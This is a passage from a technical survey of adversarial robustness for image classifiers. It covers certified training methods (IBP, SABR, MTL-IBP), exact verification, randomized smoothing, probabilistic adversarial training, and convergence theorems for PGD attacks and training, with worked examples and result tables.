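Training can remove the looseness instead. If both units of the example multiply $x$ by a weight $w$ between −1.5 and 1.5, $f$ still equals 0.2 across the whole range, but IBP's lower bound becomes $0.2-0.4|w|$. In PGD training, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero because the output does not depend on $w$. IBP training shrinks $|w|$, and once it is below 0.5, the bound proves that $f$ is positive.

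This also shows why accuracy falls. The output drops to zero at $x=-0.5$ when $w=1$, but only at $x=-1.25$ when $w=0.4$. The network has become less sensitive to $x$ everywhere, including in places where $x$ might help tell two classes apart.

Tjeng and colleagues saw the same pattern in their digit classifiers. At a budget of 0.1, a network trained on a bound from linear programming had on average 121 ReLUs that might switch within the box, compared with 546 in the PGD-trained network of the same design. About 65% of the bound-trained network's units were provably off for a given image, compared with 18% of the PGD-trained network's. Exact verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the bound-trained network and 136 seconds for the PGD-trained one. The bound-trained network's error rate on clean digits was about twice as high, at 1.89% compared with 0.96%.

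Bounds are much weaker on networks not trained for them. On small digit classifiers, Tjeng and colleagues found that the best fast method certified less than half the true distance to the nearest misclassified input.

IBP training is hard to start because the radii grow quickly in an untrained network. A layer with 100 inputs and weights of ±0.1 roughly preserves the size of a typical signal because most of the terms cancel, but it multiplies the radius by 10 because the radius depends on the weights' absolute values, which cannot cancel. Early IBP training therefore raised the budget from zero over hundreds of epochs while shifting emphasis from the clean loss to the verified loss. IBP training depended on this gradual start, which adds little to adversarial training that already works. Later work shortened the schedule with smaller initial weights and other changes.

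Tighter bounds do not necessarily train better networks. Several methods give tighter bounds than IBP. CROWN, for example, bounds each ReLU with straight lines and so keeps track of how values depend on the input. The best results still come from methods built on IBP, so a training bound apparently has to be easy to optimise as well as tight.

### Between search and bound

Newer methods combine an attack with a bound. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses PGD to choose a small box inside the permitted one and applies IBP to the small box. In the example above, if the small box is a quarter as wide, IBP bounds $f$ between 0.1 and 0.3, and the spurious failure disappears. The result is no longer an upper bound on the loss, because a harmful change may lie outside the small box.

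MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adv}}$$

Here $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the attacked image. Setting $\alpha=1$ gives IBP training, and $\alpha=0$ gives adversarial training. Since the true worst-case loss lies between these two losses, some $\alpha$ makes the combined loss equal to it. For example, if the attack reaches a loss of 0.5, the bound is 2.5 and the true worst-case loss is 0.7, the right $\alpha$ is 0.1. Another image would need a different value, so a single $\alpha$ for all images is a compromise.

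Neither mixed loss guarantees robustness by itself. A separate verifier checks the trained network, so its certificates hold even if the training loss was lower than the true worst-case loss.

In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned several of these methods under the same rules, with 300 training runs for each method on each test. They used CNN7, a standard convolutional network, and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds per image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certificate. Tiny ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. The table shows one of the better settings for each method.

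| Dataset and $L_\infty$ budget | IBP, clean / certified | SABR, clean / certified | MTL-IBP, clean / certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.52% / 94.00% | 98.75% / 93.55% | 98.66% / 93.73% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 71.40% / 55.54% | 81.96% / 64.11% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 52.59% / 35.09% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 54.18% / 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 34.24% / 20.79% | 40.61% / 28.86% | 39.75% / 30.67% |

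Adding an attack raises certified accuracy by about nine points and clean accuracy by eight to ten points at a small budget of 2/255, but it gains almost nothing at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large budgets has stalled since the first IBP methods.

Attack strength still matters in these mixed methods. The number of PGD steps and the attack's budget were among the settings that most affected SABR's results. Training with a larger budget than the one used in testing also affected the balance between clean and certified accuracy.

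All the figures in the table are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues followed common practice in the field and chose the settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

### What exact solvers found

Solvers that find the true worst case can also measure how much an attack misses. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) did this for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units. They tried to make the classifier mistake each of ten images for each of the nine other digits, for a total of 90 cases. In each case they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack, then used an exact solver called Reluplex to look for a smaller change that also fooled the classifier, reducing the distance step by step until no smaller change could exist.

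On a PGD-trained version of the network, the solver finished 81 cases under the $L_\infty$ norm. The harmful changes found by the attack lay at an average distance of 0.211, and the nearest harmful changes at 0.193. The gap averaged about 12%, as it did on the ordinary network. Carlini and colleagues read this as support for Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about gradient attacks.

Their individual cases support it less well. In many of them the nearest harmful change was 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found, because the gradient at first led away from it. Starting from random points did not help much, but when the researchers first took a small step towards the known answer, gradient descent converged to it. Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments could not rule out this weakness, a harmful region that random starts rarely lead to.

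The solver's results also confirmed that adversarial training works. In the 35 cases that the solver finished for both networks, PGD training raised the average distance to the nearest harmful change from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The distances found by the attack gave nearly the same factor, 4.3, because they were off by a similar proportion for both networks.

Tjeng and colleagues' solver was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex and could handle far larger networks. They tested it on the networks below, as well as on the small digit classifiers whose exact robust error they computed. The solver had a limit of 20 minutes per image, so the true robust accuracy lies between the values in the last two columns.

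| Network | ReLUs | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy after the solver's search | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, PGD-trained | 4,804 | 0.1 | 99.04% | 95.90% | 95.79% | 92.79% |
| Digits, bound-trained | 48,064 | 0.1 | 98.81% | 97.38% | 97.27% | 97.26% |
| Digits, bound-trained | 48,064 | 0.3 | 88.84% | 80.30% | 75.88% | 75.81% |
| CIFAR-10, bound-trained | 6,244 | 2/255 | 60.86% | 51.77% | 50.16% | 49.80% |
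| CIFAR-10, bound-trained | 107,496 | 8/255 | 27.07% | 23.48% | 22.71% | 22.40% |

On the bound-trained networks, PGD overstated robust accuracy by more than four percentage points on digits at a budget of 0.3, and by at most about two points elsewhere. The PGD-trained network is one of the smallest, but it is the hardest to judge because the solver ran out of time on 3% of its images.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then, and their developers now compete every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, for which the organisers ran every tool on the same hardware. *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026) tests α,β-CROWN on image networks with 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters, including some adversarially trained ones. The verifier runs PGD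 before splitting. On all four benchmarks, PGD found every harmful change the verifier reported, and splitting added only certificates.

This is encouraging for gradient attacks, on networks much larger than Carlini and colleagues could test. But it covers only the cases the verifier settled. A harmful change that is hard for PGD to find may also be hard for the verifier, leaving the case undecided.

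Networks trained to be verifiable are still the easiest to verify. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) includes tests on networks trained so that their outputs change only slowly with the input. On its benchmarks, a new bounding method without splitting certifies more images than strong verifiers that use splitting.

### Accuracy and scale

Critics of certified training object that its networks are too inaccurate and too small to be useful. At 8/255, the best CIFAR-10 networks in Kaulen and colleagues' study label about 54% of clean images correctly and have certificates for 35%. The PGD-trained ResNet-18 that Pang and colleagues tested labels 82.5% of images correctly when they are clean and 48.5% under AutoAttack.

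Defenders can reply that no future attack can push accuracy below the 35%, whereas a better attack may lower the 48.5%. On digits, the IBP network has a certified accuracy of 94.0% at a budget of 0.3, while PGD had already reduced Mądry and colleagues' network to 89.3%. The IBP network is therefore more robust whatever attacks come later, and its clean accuracy is almost the same.

On CIFAR-10 the reply is much weaker. The PGD-trained network would be less robust than the certified ones only if AutoAttack missed harmful changes on more than 13% of all test images. A gap that large is conceivable, since PGD missed such changes on nearly 10% of images for one digit classifier at a budget of 0.4, but AutoAttack is a much stronger test.

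The certified networks' lower score is also not mainly due to a failure to prove robustness they really have. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published versions of the main methods and attacked the resulting networks. At 8/255, the networks' accuracy under attack was only 36% to 39%, within about six points of what a quick bound could certify. At 2/255 the gap looked larger. An MTL-IBP network kept 68.8% accuracy under attack, while the quick bound certified 50.1%. Most of that gap came from the quick bound, since full verification had certified 63.2% for the original version of this network.

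Verification also takes a lot of computing time. Checking the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours in total. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which settings came out best. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that are quick to verify rather than spending ever longer on the remaining images.

### Randomized smoothing

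Randomized smoothing produces certificates without analysing the inside of the network, so it works with any architecture. It adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and the most common label has a probability of at least $p$, with $p$ above one half. Then no change to the input with an $L_2$ length below

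$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the returned label. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.9$, $R$ is 0.32.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from samples, which makes the guarantee probabilistic. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, $p$ is above 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and $R$ is 0.62. The method has at most a 0.1% chance of overestimating $p$, in which case the certificate may be false. The certificate also applies only to the combined vote, so the underlying network may still be easy to fool.

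*Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) contrasts smoothing, which certifies the same distance in every direction, with interval methods, which track how each possible change spreads through the network. Until recently, interval methods and their relatives worked with few kinds of network, but smoothing is a poor fit for $L_\infty$ budgets. The corners of the 8/255 box around a CIFAR-10 image are at an $L_2$ distance of 1.74, far outside a certified radius of 0.62.

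### Between the average case and the worst case

Smoothing uses random noise to prove something about the worst case. Another approach, probabilistic robustness, makes resistance to random noise the goal. It measures the probability that a random change, drawn from a stated distribution, leaves the label correct. A network can score well on this measure even if rare changes fool it.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) aims to raise this probability. Its attack starts from pure noise and takes 100 steps. Each step moves the image towards higher loss and towards the original, and adds a little fresh noise. The attack therefore samples changes at random, favouring harmful ones, instead of searching for the worst. When the model is then updated, the samples with the highest loss count slightly less.

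An appendix shows that, with perfect sampling and very large batches, each update follows the gradient of a quantity called the entropic risk, averaged over a reweighted set of images:

$$R_\lambda=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda L}\big]$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over random changes to one image. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $R_\lambda$ approaches the average loss, and as $\lambda$ grows, it approaches the worst loss. Suppose 1% of changes give a loss of 5 and the rest give 0.1, so the average loss is 0.15. At $\lambda=10$, the entropic risk $R_\lambda$ is 4.5, close to the worst loss. The experiments use $\lambda=0.419$, which in this example gives an entropic risk of 0.26, close to the average.

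The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reflect this. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness for two sizes of random change, both much larger than 8/255. These scores can exceed the clean accuracy, so they are presumably computed only on images the network already labels correctly.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20, 8/255 | Random changes, scale 0.1 | Random changes, scale 0.2 |
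|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| TRADES | 79.62% | 48.78% | 94.33% | 77.33% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |

Compared with PGD training, the method gains 3.6 points against the larger random changes and loses 13 points under PGD. Zhang and colleagues call the loss "nominal", but it matters if the model faces an attacker. The trade-off is better on CIFAR-100, where robustness to the larger random changes rises from 46.90% to 59.78% and accuracy under PGD falls from 22.48% to 17.50%.

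The theory does not explain why the samples should be harmful. The paper proves a lower bound on probabilistic robustness for each allowed $\lambda$, and the bound is tightest at $\lambda=0$, where training would use plain random noise. It is also doubtful that the reweighting explains the gains. With the published setting, a sample with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of zero, yet the paper credits this weighting with a three-point gain for a larger network on CIFAR-100. The gain vanishes for the ResNet-18 on the same data, which suggests that much of it may come from chance differences between training runs.

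## What has been proved about attacks found by gradient search

The evidence for PGD is mostly experimental. Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no gradient attack will do much better, and the convergence theorem for dynamic training assumes a loss with a single peak, which ReLU networks do not have. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) proves that both the attack and the training converge for small networks with two classes. With the usual activation functions, however, the theorem applies only to inputs that the network misclassifies without any attack. Most other proofs take the attack as given or concern networks with random weights.

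### The reflected loss

With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$ and a single output $f(x)$, the margin is $z = y f(x)$, and the ordinary cross-entropy is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. Mianjy and Arora's attack instead maximises the reflected loss

$$-\log(1+e^{z})$$

The ordinary and reflected losses both fall as $z$ rises, so they have the same maximisers. Like Robey and colleagues, Mianjy and Arora object to an attacker that raises an upper bound on the error count. The reflected loss is a lower bound, but it is always negative, so no value of it proves an error. Its real advantage is that its gradient stays large when the network is confident and correct. The slope of the ordinary loss has size $1/(1+e^{z})$, and that of the reflected loss has size $1/(1+e^{-z})$. At $z=5$, these are 0.007 and 0.993.

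This matters for attacks whose steps are proportional to the gradient. At $z=5$, a step on the ordinary loss is 148 times shorter than a step on the reflected loss, and at $z=10$ about 22,000 times shorter. Mianjy and Arora tested the effect on MNIST zeros and ones, using a two-layer network with 100 hidden units. The attack budget was 2 for $L_2$ attacks and 0.1 for $L_\infty$ attacks. The table gives test error under each attack, averaged over ten runs.

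| Training | $L_2$ PGD, ordinary / reflected | $L_\infty$ PGD, ordinary / reflected | FGSM, ordinary / reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3% / 25.6% | 3.3% / 28.6% | 23.6% / 23.6% |
| $L_2$ PGD | 0.2% / 3.4% | 2.2% / 2.4% | 1.3% / 1.3% |
| Reflected $L_2$ PGD | 0.0% / 0.8% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

On the network trained without attacks, the ordinary $L_2$ attack almost never succeeds, while the reflected one succeeds on about a quarter of the images. Reflection doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the sign of the gradient, because the sign is the same for both losses. It did change the result of the $L_\infty$ version of PGD in this experiment, so that attack evidently follows the raw gradient rather than its sign. An $L_2$ attack that rescales every step to a fixed length would also take the same path with either loss. Reflection therefore fixes a problem with step sizes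 that attacks using sign steps or fixed-length steps already avoid.

Training on even the nearly harmless $L_2$ attack reduced the error under the reflected attack from 25.6% to 3.4%, and Mianjy and Arora conclude that adversarial training does not need a strong attack. The weak attack probably helps because a network is not yet confident early in training, so the gradient has not yet vanished. But training on the stronger reflected attack reduced the error further, to 0.8%.

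### The attack theorem

The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of $m$ units and no offsets:

$$f(x)=\sum_{r=1}^{m} a_r\,\sigma(w_r\cdot x)$$

Each output weight $a_r$ is fixed at $+\kappa$ or $-\kappa$, and training changes only the hidden weights $W$. The activation $\sigma$ is a leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by a slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 would give the ordinary ReLU, and a slope of 1 makes the whole network linear. The attacker has an $L_2$ budget of $\nu$.

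The theorem needs an attack that fools the network by a clear distance. Mianjy and Arora call an attack $\beta$-effective if its margin $z^*$ is at most $-\beta\|W\|$, where $\|W\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared hidden weights. Suppose such an attack exists for some

$$\beta \ge 2\nu(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt m$$

Then PGD on the reflected loss, with $T$ steps of size $\eta\le 1/(\kappa^2 m\|W\|^2)$, finds an input whose margin $z_T$ satisfies

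$$\frac{1}{1+e^{z^*}} \;\le\; \frac{2}{1+e^{z_T}} + \frac{4\nu^2}{\eta T}$$

The quantity $1/(1+e^{z})$ is both the magnitude of the ordinary loss's derivative and the probability that the network gives to the wrong class. So with enough steps, PGD finds an attack under which the wrong class gets at least half the probability it would get under the best attack. This result holds for any hidden weights and any width, and PGD needs no random starts.

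The proof compares the network with a linear approximation at each step:

1. Because the network has no offsets, its output equals its gradient multiplied by the input. The linear function with the current gradient therefore agrees with the network at the current input.
2. The reflected loss is concave in $z$, so maximising it over a linear function is easy. Each PGD step brings the input closer to the best attack, unless PGD has already met the guarantee.
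3. PGD starts at the clean input, at most $\nu$ from the best attack, so it cannot keep getting closer by a fixed amount forever. The term with $T$ in the denominator measures how much can still be missing after $T$ steps.
4. The linear function misjudges the best attack only through hidden units that have switched between the current input and the best attack. These can change the margin by at most $\nu(1-\alpha)\kappa\sqrt m\,\|W\|$, which is no more than half of $\beta\|W\|$. The best attack therefore keeps at least half its effect on the linear function.

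Step 4 assumes that the current input is within $\nu$ of the best attack, although two points in the ball can be $2\nu$ apart. This assumption follows from step 2, because PGD starts within $\nu$ of the best attack and moves closer until it meets the guarantee. The published proof omits this explanation.

### What the attack theorem leaves open

The theorem as stated never guarantees that PGD causes an error, because it guarantees only half the best attack's wrong-class probability, which is always below one half. If the best attack only just reaches the decision boundary, at $z^*=0$, it gives the wrong class a probability of one half, and PGD may stop at one quarter, where $z=\log 3\approx 1.10$. Even if the best attack reaches $z^*=-2$, PGD may stop at $z=0.24$, on the correct side of the boundary.

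An intermediate inequality in the proof is stronger. As the number of steps grows, it approaches

$$1+e^{z_T}\;\le\;\big(1+e^{z^*/2}\big)^2$$

This forces $z_T$ below zero when $e^{z^*/2}$ is below $\sqrt2-1$, which means that $z^*$ is below about $-1.76$. With enough steps, PGD therefore finds an error if the best attack makes the network assign more than 85% probability to the wrong class and the condition on $\beta$ holds.

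That condition is the more serious limitation. The appendix shows that the network's gradient with respect to the input never exceeds $\kappa\sqrt m\,\|W\|$ in length. A change within the budget can therefore move the margin by at most

$$B=\nu\kappa\sqrt m\,\|W\|$$

Let $z_0$ be the margin of the clean input. Then $z^*\ge z_0-B$. But a $\beta$-effective attack must have $z^*\le-\beta\|W\|\le-2(1-\alpha)B$. Together these give

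$$z_0\;\le\;B-2(1-\alpha)B\;=\;(2\alpha-1)B$$

For any slope below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so the network already misclassifies the clean input. With a slope of 0.01, for example, the clean margin must be at most $-0.98B$. PGD starts from the clean input and returns the best point it visits, so it would return a misclassified input here even if none of its steps helped. With the ordinary ReLU, $z_0$ would have to be at most $-B$, so the theorem would guarantee success only on inputs that the network misclassifies under every permitted change.

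For slopes above one half, the theorem gives some information about correctly classified inputs, but such networks are only mildly nonlinear. Mianjy and Arora also give a version for any positive $\beta$ by shrinking the output weights $\kappa$, which shrinks $B$ in the same proportion and leaves the calculation unchanged.

The theorem therefore doesn't conflict with Marro and Lombardi's NP-completeness result, which implies that, unless P = NP, no efficient attack always finds a harmful change when one exists. Mianjy and Arora leave out attacks that barely succeed, and say finding one could take an unbounded number of steps.

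The omitted cases matter in practice because the harmful changes that PGD missed in Tjeng and colleagues' tests clustered near the edge of the budget. When harmful changes were at the same distance, well inside both budgets, PGD also found them more often on networks trained for a smaller budget.

### The training theorem

Mianjy and Arora's second theorem covers the whole training process. It assumes that a linear boundary separates the two classes and that every clean input lies on the correct side, at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary. The attack budget $\nu$ must be smaller than $\gamma$, and every input must have norm at most $R$. Each training update attacks one new example using PGD on the reflected loss, then lowers the ordinary loss on the attacked example.

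Let $\tau$ be the chosen tolerance and $\omega$ a limit on the size of the initial weights. The number of updates needed is at most

$$\frac{64\,(R+\nu)^2\,(1+\omega\gamma\alpha\kappa\sqrt m\,\tau)}{(\gamma-\nu)^2\,\alpha^2\,\tau^2}$$

and each attack needs at least $8\nu^2/(\eta\tau)$ steps. At some point during training, the share of inputs with a $\beta$-effective attack is then at most $2\tau$, on average over the random training examples. The condition on $\beta$ is the same as before.

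For $R=1$, $\gamma=0.5$, $\nu=0.25$, $\tau=0.05$ and very small initial weights, the limit is 640,000 updates with a slope of 1, compared with 102,400 when the attack budget is zero. With a slope of 0.1, the limit is 64 million. It grows without bound as the budget approaches $\gamma$.

Finding the attacks adds to this computation. With $\kappa=1/\sqrt m$, each attack needs $10\|W\|^2$ steps in this example, and this number increases as the weights grow during training. In the worst case, the total computation grows as $1/((\gamma-\nu)^4\tau^5)$, so halving the tolerance $\tau$ multiplies the total by 32.

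The proof adapts a classical argument about the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Every permitted input lies on the correct side of the straight boundary, at least $\gamma-\nu$ from it. Each update therefore increases the weights' component in the direction of a good solution, by an amount proportional to the wrong-class probability on the attacked input. The squared length of the weights grows by at most a constant per update, so their length grows at most as the square root of the number of updates. The component cannot exceed the length, so the average wrong-class probability must fall.

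Mianjy and Arora point out that this part of the result holds for any attack that stays within the budget, even one that returns the clean input. If the average wrong-class probability on attacked inputs is at most $\tau$, the attack fools the network on at most a fraction $2\tau$ of inputs. For an exact attack, the fraction of inputs fooled is the robust error. For any other attack, the bound covers only that attack, and the attack theorem is needed to show robustness to others.

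With a slope below one half, the attack theorem does not bound the full robust error. Only inputs that the network already misclassifies can then have a $\beta$-effective attack, so the share of inputs with such an attack cannot exceed the ordinary error rate. A bound on that share gives no information about the robustness of correctly classified inputs. With a slope of 1, the condition on $\beta$ disappears and the theorem bounds the full robust error, but the network is then a linear classifier, for which a formula gives the worst attack exactly.

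### Reflection and attack steps on CIFAR-10

With more than two classes, an attack must target one of the wrong classes. Mianjy and Arora target the one with the highest probability, and give an example in which this fails. The three class scores are $2x_1$, $x_1$ and $10x_2$, the input is $(1, 0)$, and the $L_2$ budget is 0.3. The scores at this input are 2, 1 and 0, so the attack targets the second class, but no permitted change raises that class's score above the first's. Moving to $(1, 0.3)$ would make the third class win, with a score of 3 against 2 for the first.

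They then trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs, varying the budget and number of steps of the training attack. The table gives accuracy under 50-step PGD with ten restarts and a budget of 8/255. The first figure in each pair is for training with attacks on the ordinary loss, and the second is for training with attacks on the reflected loss.

| Training budget | 2 steps | 4 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps |
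|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 14.2% / 14.3% | 20.7% / 20.7% | 21.0% / 21.0% | 20.8% / 20.7% |
| 4/255 | 17.8% / 17.2% | 30.3% / 30.3% | 37.6% / 37.4% | 37.3% / 37.4% |
| 8/255 | 20.1% / 20.1% | 34.2% / 34.2% | 48.9% / 48.8% | 48.9% / 48.8% |
| 16/255 | 16.2% / 16.0% | 21.5% / 21.4% | 48.7% / 48.7% | 45.3% / 44.8% |

Reflecting the loss changes robust accuracy by at most about 0.6 points, as expected if the training attack used sign steps, which most $L_\infty$ attacks do. The number of steps matters far more. At 8/255, going from 4 to 16 steps raises robust accuracy from 34.2% to 48.9% and lowers clean accuracy from 87.7% to 78.4%. Adding another 16 steps makes no difference.

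The extra steps may help mainly by letting the attack move farther from the original input. Training with two-step attacks at a budget of 8/255 gives 90.5% clean and 20.1% robust accuracy, close to the 90.1% and 21.0% from 16 steps at a budget of 2/255. An attack with too few steps has much the same effect as one with a smaller budget. These results also qualify the conclusion Mianjy and Arora draw from MNIST, since training on a weak attack lowered robust accuracy by almost 15 points here.

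### Guarantees for very wide networks

Other proofs drop the assumption of linearly separable data and require very wide networks instead. If a network is wide enough, training can fit the data while barely moving the weights from their random starting values. The network's output is almost linear in the weights near those values, which makes training much easier to analyse. Researchers call this the lazy regime, or the neural tangent kernel regime.

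Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, use this approach for deep ReLU networks. Write $L_A(\theta)$ for the average training loss under the attack $A$ used in training, and $L^*(\theta)$ for the average worst-case loss. Training keeps the weights within a set distance of their starting point. With high probability, some network along the way satisfies

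$$L_A(\theta_t)\;\le\;\min_{\theta\ \text{nearby}} L^*(\theta)+\tau$$

The left-hand side is the loss under the training attack, not the worst-case loss. The theorem holds for any attack, even one that changes nothing, in which case the theorem bounds only the clean loss. Gao and colleagues say that a stronger training attack gives a stronger guarantee. For a network trained on PGD, the theorem guarantees resistance to PGD but not to harmful changes that PGD misses.

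For a network with $H$ layers and a tolerance of $\tau$, the required width grows as $H^{16}/\tau^7$. Halving the tolerance multiplies the width by 128, and doubling the number of layers multiplies it by 65,536.

The guarantee is useful only if a network with a low worst-case loss exists near the starting point. Gao and colleagues prove that one does for two-layer networks with smooth activations, assuming the corresponding infinitely wide model can fit the data robustly. The required width is generally exponential in the input dimension. *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (2020), by Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, reduces the required width and amount of computation to polynomial for ReLU networks. According to Mianjy and Arora, its guarantee also concerns the attack used in training, and the paper does not analyse how well that attack searches.

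Gao and colleagues also prove that robust training needs more capacity than ordinary training, which is consistent with Mądry and colleagues' experiments with small networks. Some networks can fit $n$ training points in $d$ dimensions with on the order of $n$ parameters. To fit them robustly, a class of models needs a VC dimension (the largest number of points the models can label in every possible way) of at least the order of $nd$. For MNIST's 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each, $nd$ is about 47 million.

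In a later paper, *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) prove that wide networks trained in the lazy regime remain vulnerable to a single gradient step, even when they are guaranteed to classify new clean inputs well. One way to reconcile this with Gao and colleagues' theorems is that a robust network may lie much farther from the starting point than lazy training normally moves. Gao and colleagues let that distance depend on the data and the allowed perturbations.

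Some recent theory therefore studies networks whose weights move far enough to learn new features. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) analyse a two-layer student network that learns from the predictions of a robust teacher. In their model, one patch of each image carries the signal and the others contain noise. They prove that if the teacher is confident on images the student cannot learn robustly, the student memorises the noise and is not robust on new images. This does not happen if the teacher is uncertain on those images.

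Their proof also takes the attack as given, defining it as the exact maximiser of the loss among changes to the signal patch. This rules out a poor search within that patch as the cause of the failure. But the attack never alters the noise patches, so the proof does not show whether training on a broader attack would have made the student less likely to memorise them.

### Exact attacks without convergence

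Training can fail to converge even when the attack is exact and the classifier is linear. Balcan and colleagues study data in which each input value has an average of $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other. A value is non-robust if $\mu$ is no larger than the $L_\infty$ budget $\epsilon$, because the attacker can then erase or reverse the difference between the classes. Training alternates between finding the best attack on the current classifier and finding the best classifier against that attack.

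Suppose an input value averages $\mu=0.01$ for the positive class, an attack can change it by at most $\epsilon=0.02$, and the classifier gives it a positive weight. The best attack on that class lowers the value by 0.02, so its average becomes $-0.01$. Retraining on the attacked data makes the weight negative. The next attack therefore raises the value by 0.02, its average becomes $0.03$, and retraining makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never settle if there are enough non-robust values like this one and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

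The game nevertheless has an equilibrium, in which the classifier gives every non-robust value a weight of zero. The attacker moves each of these values by only 0.01, half the budget, so that its average is zero for both classes and the classifier can learn nothing from it. Using the full budget would not increase the loss, because the weight is zero, but it would make the value useful to the classifier again.

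They tested this on artificial data with one robust value, which matched the label 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. Alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. They also tried putting the formula for the exact attack into the loss, so that the attack changes with the weights, and minimising that loss directly. This gave about 70% clean accuracy and about 70% robust accuracy.

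The failure comes from training the classifier for too many steps against a fixed attack. On MNIST zeros and ones, with a linear classifier and a budget of 64/255, alternating training was about as robust as the direct method when the classifier took one gradient step per attack. Its robust accuracy fell by about 10 points with two steps and by almost 20 with three.

Standard adversarial training computes a new attack for every update, which is the one-step case. By Danskin's theorem, that step follows the same gradient as the direct method whenever the worst attack is unique. The non-convergence result is therefore more relevant to methods that generate a set of adversarial examples and then train on it for a long time than to Mądry and colleagues' procedure.

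### Gradient search on random networks

Deng, He and colleagues proved a result about PGD on a neural network in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020), before Mianjy and Arora published the attack theorem they describe as the first of its kind. The 2020 result covers networks with one hidden layer, a smooth version of the ReLU, and random weights, so it describes the start of training. If the network is wide enough and the $L_2$ budget small enough, PGD with a small step size $\eta$ gets close to a local peak of the loss in on the order of $1/\eta^2$ steps.

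The proof shows that the gradient does not vanish inside the ball, so PGD is very unlikely to stop there. It reaches the surface, where no saddle points can trap it. The required width is of order $d^{5/2}$, which is about 17 million units for an MNIST image, ignoring constants. The theorem also does not show that the local peak PGD reaches is the highest one. But Deng and colleagues find that smaller inputs, with a proportionally smaller budget, bring the local peaks closer together. They suggest that this may partly explain the similar losses in Mądry and colleagues' restart experiments.

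*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves a global convergence result for a different game on random networks. Each of two players controls the input to a fixed two-layer network, and the payoff depends on both outputs. The players alternate gradient steps. With high probability, they come within a tolerance $\tau$ of an equilibrium in roughly $1/\tau$ steps, up to a logarithmic factor.

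In their proof, the hidden layers are at least 256 times as wide as the inputs and outputs. Random networks of this width have no flat regions near the starting point, so the gradients there can vanish only at an equilibrium. Training may remove this property, and Liang and colleagues' example with one ReLU shows how a flat region can stop an attack. The game also has no perturbation budget, and its payoff penalizes large outputs, which a classification loss does not do. So the theorem is a step towards understanding attacks on inputs, but it does not cover PGD inside adversarial training.

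### A guarantee for black-box attacks

Some attackers can query a network but cannot see its gradients. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, give a method for this black-box setting and prove that, under certain assumptions, it finds an adversarial example within a fixed number of rounds. Each round works as follows:

1. Train a small substitute network to copy the target's answers on a set of stored images.
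2. Attack the substitute with a few gradient steps inside the current search region.
3. Query the target with the result, and stop if it makes the same error as the substitute.
4. Otherwise, store the image with the target's answer and shrink the search region around it.

Let $r$ be the initial $L_\infty$ radius and $s$ the factor by which the region shrinks. On every stored image, the substitute's top class must lead the next by more than $2c$. Let $G$ bound how fast its outputs can change with the input. The method then succeeds after at most about

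$$\frac{\ln(rG/c)}{\ln(1/s)}$$

rounds. In the experiments $r$ is 0.125 and $s$ is 0.99. If $G$ were 10 and $c$ were 0.1, the limit would be about 252 rounds.

In the proof, the region eventually becomes so small that the substitute must give the newest attacked image the same label as the previous one. This label is wrong, because the newest image fools the substitute. The substitute has also learned to copy the target's label on the previous image, so the target must have misclassified that image.

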